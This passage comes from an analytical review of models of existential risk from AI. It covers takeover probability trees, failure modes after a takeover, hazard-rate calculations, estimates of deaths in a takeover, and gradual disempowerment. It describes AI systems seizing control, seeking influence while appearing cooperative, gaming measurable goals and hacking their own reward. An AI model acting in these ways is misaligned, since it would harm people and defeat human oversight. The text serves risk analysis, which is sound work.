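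Growiec and Prettner argue that limits on AI wouldn't last, because competitors who didn't limit their AI would win. They may be right, but that prediction about competition belongs in the tree as a high value of p₂. It doesn't show that fast growth requires a takeover. They also cite earlier work by Growiec in which fully automating either production or research is enough to cause explosive growth. Commanding an army isn't a research task, so humans might still be able to govern if laboratories were fully automated.

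This assumption affects any decision based on the tree. If abundance requires a takeover, people can have it only by accepting the risks that follow. But if the economy can grow quickly while people keep control, they can get much of the benefit and still correct a mistake.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

The assumption that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover is harder to defend. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their focus on takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, and they conclude that the total risk is higher than the risk they model.

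*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intended the deaths. This could be a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. The first three cases don't require an AI takeover. For example, a state might lose control of a war after using AI to design a weapon, even though it remained in full control of the AI.

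*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises a problem for the first junction as well. It argues that AI doesn't need to reach human level to become a source of existential risk, in which case a world without transformative AI isn't automatically safe. Repairing the formula would take two more terms:

(1 − p₁)r₀ + p₁(1 − p₂)r₁

Here r₀ and r₁ are the probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe in the two branches that the tree treats as free of risk. These terms matter most to people who think a takeover is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a takeover a 1% chance and expects one takeover in ten to end in catastrophe. The original formula gives them a p(doom) of 0.1%. If the other 99% of futures carry a 1% risk of catastrophe from misuse or accidents, the total rises to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the branches that the tree treats as free of risk.

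A modeller can guard against omissions by including a branch for whatever the others miss. Critch and Russell do something like this in *TASRA* (2023), which sorts the harms AI could do to society into six types. Five depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. The remaining type is partly meant to cover any harms the other five miss.

### Handing over control voluntarily

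Slow losses of control are hard to place in the tree. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. It contrasts this with abrupt takeover, as does *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes such scenarios.

But a takeover in Growiec and Prettner's sense can also be voluntary, and Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same competitive pressure to give up decisions. Growiec and Prettner would say a takeover had occurred once people could no longer take those decisions back. Someone who says "there will be no takeover, only gradual disempowerment" may therefore be agreeing with them in different words.

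The next junction, whether the AI that took over is misaligned, causes a deeper difficulty. The question makes sense when one AI, or a group with shared goals, is in charge, but after a gradual handover there might be millions of systems working for different owners. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if every system did what its designers intended, because the economy and the state could stop serving people once neither needed them. It's unclear whether p₃ should be low in such a world, because the individual systems are aligned, or high, because their combined effect conflicts with human flourishing.

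The tree also only partly covers Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway. Growiec and Prettner apply her term to the mounting side effects of growth, but only in a world that AI already runs. The collapse she describes can happen without an overt takeover, and the tree has no branch for that case.

### Disempowerment counted as extinction

In the tree, "doom" covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. But when Growiec and Prettner calculate the value of each outcome, they give a takeover by a misaligned AI a value of zero, the same as immediate extinction, even if people survive without power.

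Whether that is reasonable depends on the kind of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people remain wealthy, perhaps because they own capital or receive a basic income, but their share of economic influence keeps shrinking. Their quality of life need not fall below today's. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, even though the economy as a whole looks rich.

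A value of zero may be close enough for absolute disempowerment, especially if it ends in extinction. It is a poor fit for an outcome in which people live comfortably for centuries but can't choose their future. Kulveit and colleagues regard even that as an enormous loss of human potential, and someone could reasonably give it a low value. But it should have its own branch, so that the modeller has to choose a value for it.

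Surveys often combine the two outcomes as well. One of the largest surveys of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. A person who answers 10% might mean 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse. A modeller who uses that answer for one branch of a tree and values the branch at zero treats all of it as extinction.

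### Counting the branches

Growiec and Prettner conclude that many plausible scenarios lead to doom and fewer lead to a post-scarcity future. This is correct as a description of their list, which has five ways for a takeover to go wrong and one for it to go well. But the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

The number of branches depends on how finely a modeller divides the possibilities. Splitting "a pollutant kills everyone" into pollution of the air, the water and the soil would add two routes to doom without making doom more probable, because the three would share the original probability. The ends of a tree can also differ in probability even when both answers to each question are equally likely. If each of the four questions were a coin toss, the two catastrophic ends, of five in total, would have a combined probability of about 19%. The world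 without transformative AI would have a probability of 50%, because the question of whether such AI arrives comes first.

Forecasters don't treat branches as equally likely either. On the Metaculus question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 people gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, leaving about 25% for the other two combined.

The count is also easy to reverse. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) begins with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper identifies four main ways that could happen. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) notes that this reverses the usual approach, since it starts from destruction and looks for ways out.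 This division gives four routes to survival and one to destruction, but the number of routes is no reason to feel safer.

A related argument is better than the one about counting. After a takeover, the post-scarcity future requires the AI to be both aligned and corrigible, so either failure is enough for doom. Each extra requirement can only lower the chance of success, but how much it does so depends on the probabilities. If two requirements each have a 99% chance of being met, the chance of success is about 98%, but if each has a 50% chance, it is 25%. Doom also requires transformative AI to arrive and take over first.

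Growiec and Prettner also argue that there is one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong. A word has one correct spelling and many wrong ones, but most printed words are spelled correctly because writers don't choose letters at random. The chance of getting an AI's goals wrong likewise depends on how reliably developers can find the right ones, not on how many wrong ones exist. Growiec and Prettner give reasons to doubt that reliability, including the race between AI companies and the lack of a second attempt after a takeover, and these are reasons to raise p₃.

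## Tracing what happens after an AI takeover

A tree of outcomes gives the probability that a takeover ends badly, but a modeller also needs to know how long people survive before it does. Growiec and Prettner describe five ways a takeover could go wrong, which they call failure modes. For four of them, they specify the survival probability, M(t).

### Five ways to fail

In the first failure mode, the AI gives no weight to human survival. It maximizes the supply of something else, such as the paperclips in Bostrom's thought experiment, and takes the energy and materials that people need. Growiec and Prettner set M(t) to zero from the moment of takeover. This is a simplification, since even an indifferent AI would presumably need some time to build over the world's farmland.

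The second failure mode is a goal that omits something people need. Suppose people need two goods, C₁ and C₂, and the AI values only C₁. C₂ could be fresh water or a survivable air temperature. Providing C₂ uses resources and doesn't advance the AI's goal, so the AI provides as little of it as possible.

People may be safe for a while if providing what the AI values also requires providing what people need. For example, an AI that values only the supply of food has to keep the climate mild as long as food grows in open fields. If it later invents a way to make food in sealed factories, it no longer has a reason to do so. In this case, the probability of human survival is 1 until the invention and 0 afterwards.

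In the third failure mode, the AI's goal includes something lethal. Growiec and Prettner's examples include bacteria that help produce energy but kill humans, and a new addictive drug that causes bliss. The drug would have been hard to exclude from the AI's goals if nobody had encountered it before those goals became fixed. M(t) again drops from 1 to 0 on a single date, which may be the day of the takeover or much later.

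These sudden drops appear only if the modeller knows the date. Suppose instead that the AI has a 2% chance each year of inventing the sealed food factories. The survival probability is then e^(−0.02t), and people survive for fifty years on average. A constant 2% yearly risk of a war that kills everyone would produce the same curve, so a modeller can't tell from the curve alone whether people face one hidden flaw in the AI's goals or a danger that recurs every year.

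The fourth failure mode is an AI that ignores the side effects of growth. Wars and engineered diseases might become more likely, pollutants might build up, or people might lose their sense of purpose and their ties to each other. The hazard rate rises smoothly as consumption grows, so extinction could come in any year but becomes more likely over time.

In this model the danger is gradual, but extinction is still a single event, since on any given day humanity either survives or doesn't. That is a reasonable way to model a nuclear war, but it works less well for a population that shrinks over a century as people slowly lose their health, because their lives would be getting worse long before the last of them died.

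In the fifth failure mode, the AI stops working. It might alter itself to receive unlimited reward without doing its job, or predict a future so bad that it switches itself off. By then people would depend on factories and computers that only the AI can run. They would have to rebuild what they could by hand, perhaps while fighting each other for what was left. Growiec and Prettner give no survival formula for this case because it might not be an existential catastrophe.

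If the AI stopped working, the harm would presumably depend on how long it had been in charge. Most farmers and engineers would still remember how to do their jobs after two years, but nobody would after eighty. People would become vulnerable gradually, even though the breakdown would be sudden.

| Failure mode | Survival probability after takeover | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI indifferent to humans | 0 from the start | Abrupt, at takeover |
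| Goal omits something people need | 1, then 0 once the AI can do without it | Abrupt, immediate or delayed |
| Goal includes something lethal | 1, then 0 once the AI produces it | Abrupt, immediate or delayed |
| Side effects of growth | Falls smoothly towards 0 | Gradual |
| AI stops working | 1, then unknown | Abrupt and delayed, after growing dependence |

Growiec and Prettner describe the first three failure modes as decisive and the fourth as accumulative, in Kasirzadeh's terms. "Decisive" describes the cause here, since the second and third could kill everyone centuries after the takeover. The first, indifference, could also begin late, because an AI that starts out aligned but isn't corrigible might lose its concern for people when it redesigns itself.

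### Expected survival when the hazard rises

For the fourth failure mode, Growiec and Prettner make the hazard rate proportional to the natural logarithm of consumption:

m(t) = ε · log C(t)

Here ε sets how dangerous consumption is. If consumption starts at C₀ and grows at a constant rate g, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so

m(t) = ε(log C₀ + gt)

Take ε = 0.001 as an illustration, with growth of 30% a year. If C₀ is 1, the hazard is zero at takeover and rises by 0.03 percentage points a year. The survival probability is e^(−εgt²/2), and adding it up over all future years gives the expected survival time:

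√(π / (2εg)) = √(3.1416 / 0.0006) ≈ 72 years

Because of the square root, making consumption four times as dangerous would only halve this figure.

The starting level of consumption, C₀, also matters. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the amount below which people die, so C₀ = 1 would mean that people barely survive on the day of the takeover. Their own calculations start from today's consumption, and their results imply that C₀ is about 47,000, which looks more like a yearly amount in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. The logarithm of 47,000 is about 10.8, so the hazard is already 1.1% a year at takeover, and expected survival falls to about 47 years.

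| Years after takeover | Hazard, C₀ = 1 | Still alive, C₀ = 1 | Hazard, C₀ = 47,000 | Still alive, C₀ = 47,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.1% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.75% | 91% | 1.8% | 70% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 69% | 2.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 22% | 4.1% | 8% |

If people today consumed a hundred times what they need to survive, which seems more realistic, expected survival would be about 59 years. The choice of unit alone can therefore change the estimate by decades.

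A bigger problem with the high starting value is that the hazard jumps from zero to 1.1% on the day the AI takes over, and only then starts to rise gradually. Growiec and Prettner assume no existential risk in a world without a takeover, even at the same level of consumption. Yet after a takeover, that initial level of consumption accounts for more than half of the yearly hazard during the first 36 years of the 30% growth path. Even with no growth, a constant hazard of 1.1% would give people an expected 93 years. Someone could defend the jump by assuming that human safety precautions end at the takeover, but an AI that was aligned at the time would have little reason to abandon them.

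Their alternative formula puts a ceiling on the hazard:

m(t) = m̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1)))

where m̄ is the ceiling and ζ, which they set at 0.00005, controls how quickly the hazard approaches it. If consumption starts at 47,000, the hazard starts at about 90% of the ceiling and comes within 1% of it in under three years. For practical purposes this is a constant hazard that begins at takeover.

### Spending to hold the hazard down

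In these examples nobody spends anything on reducing the danger. Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* included such spending, with a hazard rate that Growiec and Prettner write as

m = m̃ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where H is the amount of "safety goods" and m̃ is a constant. If ε is 1 and β is 2, consumption can quadruple without raising the hazard as long as safety goods double. Spending a fixed share of output on safety makes C and H grow at the same rate, and the hazard then still rises if ε is larger than β.

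A non-corrigible AI in the fourth failure mode doesn't recognize the danger and provides no safety goods. Applied as written, the formula would then give an infinite hazard, so Growiec and Prettner drop the safety term.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed the model further. Let A be the most that society could consume with its technology, and x the share it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

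δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology raises the hazard, but a society that held its consumption steady while technology improved would become safer, because β is larger than α.

A planner who weighs consumption against survival spends nothing on safety at first, because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the hazard rises. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as an economy develops.

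Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. A constant hazard, however small, adds up to infinity. A hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and shrinks by 0.4% of itself each year adds up to 0.25, which gives humanity a 78% chance of never dying out from this cause.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner makes the hazard fall quickly enough only if risk aversion is above one, which puts a ceiling on the value of extra consumption. In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving.

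Faster growth makes survival more likely in this model. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the survival probability by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity spends less time in the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* adds that stopping growth isn't safe if any risky technology already exists. In Growiec and Prettner's fourth failure mode, however, faster growth brings extinction closer. The two results are compatible because only the first model includes a response to the danger.

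After a takeover, only the AI can respond, so its corrigibility is crucial. In the example that starts at 47,000, if the AI recognizes the danger on the day of the takeover and reduces the hazard by 5% a year from then on, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely. The chance is 54% if the AI starts after twenty years and 24% if it starts after fifty. A gradual danger leaves time for correction, but delay lowers the chance of survival because humanity may die out in the meantime and the hazard has further to fall.

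Wealth may also improve safety less than the planner's calculation suggests. One critic in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that even rich countries may spend heavily on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Several AIs sharing control of the world might have the same problem. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to dominate the others eventually, which would end the rivalry but might involve a dangerous fight first.

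### Does a misaligned takeover kill everyone?

In their main calculations, Growiec and Prettner assume that a misaligned AI kills everyone at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend a similar view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't directly give an AI a desire to help people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that developers instead reward behaviour, such as giving answers people approve of. An AI that gained more power might best satisfy the resulting goals by drugging people so that they express happiness. Or it might want something as far from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar.

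In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that such an AI would not leave people alone just because it had plenty of resources elsewhere. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the light that reaches Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of its energy. Yudkowsky compares asking for that light to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse to hand over.

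The comparison shows that even a small sacrifice requires some reason to make it. But Arnault would probably give up $77 to avoid killing someone, and the AI's choice is closer to that, since people already depend on the sunlight to survive. So the question is whether the AI would care about people even slightly.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led language model alignment at OpenAI, says in a reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but he puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He estimates that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by something like a month. Because both amounts are so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed people.

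Christiano accepts that a weak AI might kill most people because that is the easiest way to win a conflict. He considers this motive negligible for a very powerful AI, which could protect itself from humans with very little effort. An AI that takes over early, while people can still fight back, could therefore be deadlier than one that takes over later with overwhelming power.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, without acquiring it through deals with humans that they then honour, he expects about 50% of living people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, so some of the deaths could come long after the takeover.

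Of the three causes of death Greenblatt considers, the largest source of extinction risk is industrial expansion, in which AIs boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for materials. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because other civilizations, including aliens they meet later, might offer them something in return.

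A small motive might not be enough if the AIs are so impatient that a month's delay matters a lot to them, if they are racing each other and can't agree to slow down, or if they never get round to such a minor priority. Greenblatt first puts the chance of such a failure at 20%, then lowers it to about 15% because the AIs might care much more than slightly. Overall, he gives industrial expansion a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone.

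Greenblatt adds about a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs might also actively want to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to death. The takeover itself could also be violent. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the fighting and any failed takeover attempts to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half. This figure is an average across very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would die. One commentator finds death rates below 5% or above 95% more plausible than rates near 35%, even in very violent takeovers.

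### Replies and other estimates

Most of the disagreement with Greenblatt is about his 85% chance that the AIs would care at least a little. One reader of his notes accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at 10–15% at most. At 15%, with Greenblatt's other figures unchanged, the AIs would have a strong enough motive to protect people from industrial expansion in only about one takeover in eight, compared with about seven in ten under his own figures. Another respondent put expected deaths at around 89%, given a takeover.

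A second objection concerns what caring slightly means. A month's delay might lose an AI only a billionth of the resources it could ever reach, but that billionth could be a galaxy. If the AI weighs saving the people on Earth against everything else it could do with a galaxy, a weak preference for people won't be enough to save them. Greenblatt replies that by caring slightly he means being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. He suggests that most people have this attitude, since they wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

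Greenblatt is right that this kind of concern exists, but it's unclear how often training would produce it. Soares thinks any weak preference about humans would probably become distorted, so that something other than existing people would satisfy it better. He thinks humanity would, at best, live like animals in a zoo. Sparing people would require little sacrifice from an AI, so a small amount of concern could be enough, but that is no reason to expect an AI to have it. Greenblatt also presents his figures as rough guesses.

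Christiano's figures are easy to misread because they cover different outcomes. He said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die (Fortune, 2023). In the same interview, he put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at up to 50%.

His more detailed list from that year shows how both figures could be right. He gave AI takeover a 22% probability, with 15% for takeover by AIs that humans build and 7% for takeover by later AIs that those AIs build. He gave an 11% probability to a takeover that kills most people within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. He gave another 9% to most people dying in the same period for other reasons, such as more destructive wars. His total probability that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within those ten years was 46%. That total also includes 15% for other failures, such as a permanent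 dystopia.

None of these figures is conditional on a takeover. Dividing 11% by 22% suggests that about half of takeovers kill most people, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. Christiano's implied figure could be somewhat higher, since the 11% leaves out deaths after the first ten years. It also doesn't directly measure the chance of extinction, because most people can die without everyone dying. Christiano warned that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another.

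*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes further than either of them in treating survival without power as the default outcome. It argues that an AI far stronger than humanity could keep people alive using very few of its resources, provided it is aligned enough not to prefer their extinction. Training on human writing might make it that aligned, just as people probably wouldn't want to wipe out an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses.

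The disagreement changes the forecast of extinction much more than the forecast of existential catastrophe. If a misaligned takeover has a 10% probability and always kills everyone, the probability of extinction by this route is 10%. On Greenblatt's figures, it is 2.5%, and there is a 7.5% probability that some people survive for at least 300 years without control over their future. If that loss of control is permanent and drastic, the whole 10% is still existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Where people survive, the catastrophe would date from the loss of control, because there would be no extinction to date it by.

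## Tracing a loss of human influence without a takeover

Growiec and Prettner's five failure modes all begin with AI systems in control. But people could also lose their influence over the future without any AI trying to take it. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes takeover, where AI systems seize power, from other ways people could become powerless. For example, a small group might use AI to dominate everyone else, or AI might make the world too complex for people to understand and control.

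Two detailed accounts describe how things could go badly wrong without any human or machine seizing power. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, AI damages the systems that society depends on until a shock brings them down. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the same systems may work better than ever while serving people less and less, so the outcome doesn't require any of them to break.

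### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative pathway to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the combined harm may be irreversible. In this scenario, many AI systems cause limited disruptions, such as a wave of fraud or a period of mass unemployment. Society survives each disruption but copes less well with the next.

A collapse could become likely even if the shocks never get any bigger. Suppose the world suffers one serious shock a year on average, and collapses if a shock is larger than its resilience, R. If shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that large shocks are much rarer than small ones, the hazard rate is

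m = e^(−R)

Let R start at 7, and suppose that AI wears away a quarter of a unit each year.

| Year | Resilience | Yearly hazard | Chance of no collapse so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.09% | 100% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.1% | 96% |
| 20 | 2 | 13.5% | 58% |

The hazard rises almost 150-fold in twenty years, although the average shock stays the same size. After ten years, people would most likely have seen no collapse and might think society was coping well.

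Kasirzadeh illustrates the pathway with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants keep people company and help them make decisions, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online.

At first the harms look separate. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into homes through household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments watch people so closely that they censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology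 and finance.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse during the blackouts, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors in the turmoil, which spreads the damage. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

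No AI in this scenario seeks power or ends up with it. The harms come from many ordinary systems with different owners, whereas a decisive pathway such as the paperclip maximizer starts from one superintelligent AI. That AI could reach every important system, while the harms of 2040 spread through particular connections, as when a blackout disrupts a stock market. A superintelligence also accelerates towards catastrophe because every resource it gains helps it gain more. The accumulative pathway develops slowly, as disruptions aggravate one another and use up society's capacity to correct itself.

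### A process that ends in an event

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis includes a triggering event, so the accumulative pathway isn't entirely gradual. The gradual erosion explains the collapse only if the same trigger would not have caused one earlier. In the numerical example, society survives a shock of size 3 before year sixteen but collapses if the shock comes later, so the erosion explains the collapse. A shock of size 8 would cause a collapse in any year, so the erosion would be irrelevant.

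The cyberattack of 2040 is an awkward trigger because Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance can be enough once systems are fragile, while simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The story supports her hypothesis only if people with stable markets and more trust in each other would have recovered from the same attack, which is plausible but is an assumption of the scenario.

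Financial crises, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses in discussing Kasirzadeh's distinction, are a clearer example. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept absorbing shocks and nobody saw a reason for stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a single shock could spread through the whole system and cause a sudden crash.

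A modeller could represent the accumulative pathway with a rising hazard rate, as Growiec and Prettner do for the side effects of growth. Ord's "single decisive event" would have to be the trigger, but calling the trigger decisive is misleading when society is fragile, because another would probably follow soon. If resilience stayed at 2 in the example above, preventing one fatal shock would give people only about seven more years on average, while restoring resilience to 7 would give them about 1,100.

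### Recovery and prediction

Civilizations have collapsed before, and humanity has always recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilization, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, and the world recovered from the pandemic too. Q, Sienicki and Sienicki's term for the chance of avoiding a permanent loss after a catastrophe, could still be high.

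Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* gives a better reason to expect permanence. He suggests that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well because being useful is the best way to get it. Eventually people depend on automation so much that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few of them misbehave, which worsens the crisis and sets off more failures.

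Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". It resembles the collapse of 2040, except that powerful AI systems survive it and people can't get rid of them. That would make the loss permanent even if people could rebuild their power grids. But this scenario requires AI systems with dangerous goals, and Kasirzadeh's account was meant to work without them. So her version needs some other obstacle to recovery, such as wars that never end or destruction too severe to repair.

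Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to warning signs and critical thresholds that a simple paperclip scenario leaves out. This only partly answers the objection, since a more realistic model is of little use if nobody can measure its inputs. She acknowledges that researchers still need methods for calculating how small risks combine.

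Prediction may not be necessary, however. Vredenburgh notes that since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to find out how banks would cope with a sudden shock. A regulator can run such a test without knowing when the next crisis will come. Similarly, a government could test how long its hospitals would keep running if their AI systems stopped, and require them to be able to run for longer.

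Without a takeover, it may be harder to get anyone to act. Vredenburgh points out that people might ban a dangerous technology after an accident, but a system that is quietly becoming fragile may have no serious accidents until it is too late. Christiano adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

Caution about individual decisions doesn't help much either. Suppose that each of 100 uses of AI has an independent 0.1% chance of being the final step that causes disaster. A regulator who looks at them one at a time might reasonably approve them all, since each has large benefits and a tiny risk. Together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid a serious enough chance of very serious harm, has opposite implications depending on whether they apply it to one decision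 or to the whole set.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Gradual disempowerment can happen in a society that never becomes fragile. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on people to do their work. If AI could do that work instead, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them do so.

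Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have money to spend. A firm that replaces its workers with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. As wages shrink, ordinary people account for a smaller share of spending and have less influence over what firms produce. A larger share of production could then go to supplying other firms with chips, energy and machines.

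Culture also depends on people, who create ideas, choose between them and pass them on. An idea that ruins the lives of everyone who adopts it usually spreads poorly, because too few of them stay healthy enough to pass it on. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and also selected and repeated one another's work, the spread of harmful ideas would no longer depend on healthy people.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives citizens some bargaining power even without elections. A government that taxed automated firms and employed AI officials and police could ignore a general strike. Rulers who live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because they have less need to bargain with taxpayers but still need soldiers who will obey them.

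*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces. Military leaders may conclude that AI is faster and cheaper than human operators, and that refusing to use it would be irresponsible. Replacing those operators would remove people's ability to disobey orders, a safeguard that mattered in the history of nuclear weapons. As a remedy, the paper proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

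People could lose influence before AI works without them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, they could still drive out people who work alone.

### How the losses reinforce one another

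People who lose influence in one domain might hope to regain it through another, for example by voting for a government that taxes automated firms. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) explains why this might fail. Companies with economic power can fund political campaigns and control the media. Governments decide which industries stay profitable, and popular stories about progress affect both what people buy and what politicians can propose. If AI weakens human influence in the economy, politics and culture together, people become less able to use any one of them to correct the others.

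A simple calculation shows how much these links could matter. Let x be the share of today's influence that people still have, and assume for simplicity that it is the same in the economy, culture and the state. On its own, each domain would lose 2% of its remaining influence a year. Losses elsewhere add up to another 10 percentage points to that rate, so that

dx/dt = −x[0.02 + 0.1(1 − x)]

| Years | Influence left, domains separate | Influence left, domains linked |
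|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 72% |
| 20 | 67% | 37% |
| 30 | 55% | 14% |
| 40 | 45% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how this process differs from the accumulative pathway. This process has no shocks, and even in the worst year people lose less than four percentage points of their original influence. After forty years they have hardly any influence left, but nobody could identify a day when they were disempowered.

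Christiano describes a similar decline, which he calls "going out with a whimper", in the first half of *What failure looks like*. AI is better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure than goals they can't. Police forces could use it to reduce reported crime, which is easier than preventing crime, perhaps by suppressing complaints. For a while, people would notice and correct some of these failures. Eventually they would need AI to understand the problems, and that AI would pursue measurable goals too. Christiano expects that people would get richer for some of this time, and that educated people would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

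Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) and his later paper with Russell, *TASRA*, both tell a story in which management software becomes so good that companies can replace most of their managers. Companies that keep theirs fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They retire their workers on generous terms and sell people cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they have done harm. By the time people realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the companies are too well defended to stop. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

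Critch then changes the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of falling behind, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend soon catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so correcting or shutting down one company may achieve little. Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure as well as giving individual systems better goals.

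In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such changes. Once AI systems do most of the world's work, almost everyone doing that work, counting the AI systems, would oppose going back. People would also have no alternative to relying on the AI systems. The handover would then have a point of no return, but people might not recognize it even in hindsight.

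### Help from AI, ownership and votes

Critch's story, in which automated companies' goals turn out to conflict with human survival, faces a serious objection. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, an automated company could compete in the production web and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. AI advisers could also warn people that they were losing control and suggest what to do about it.

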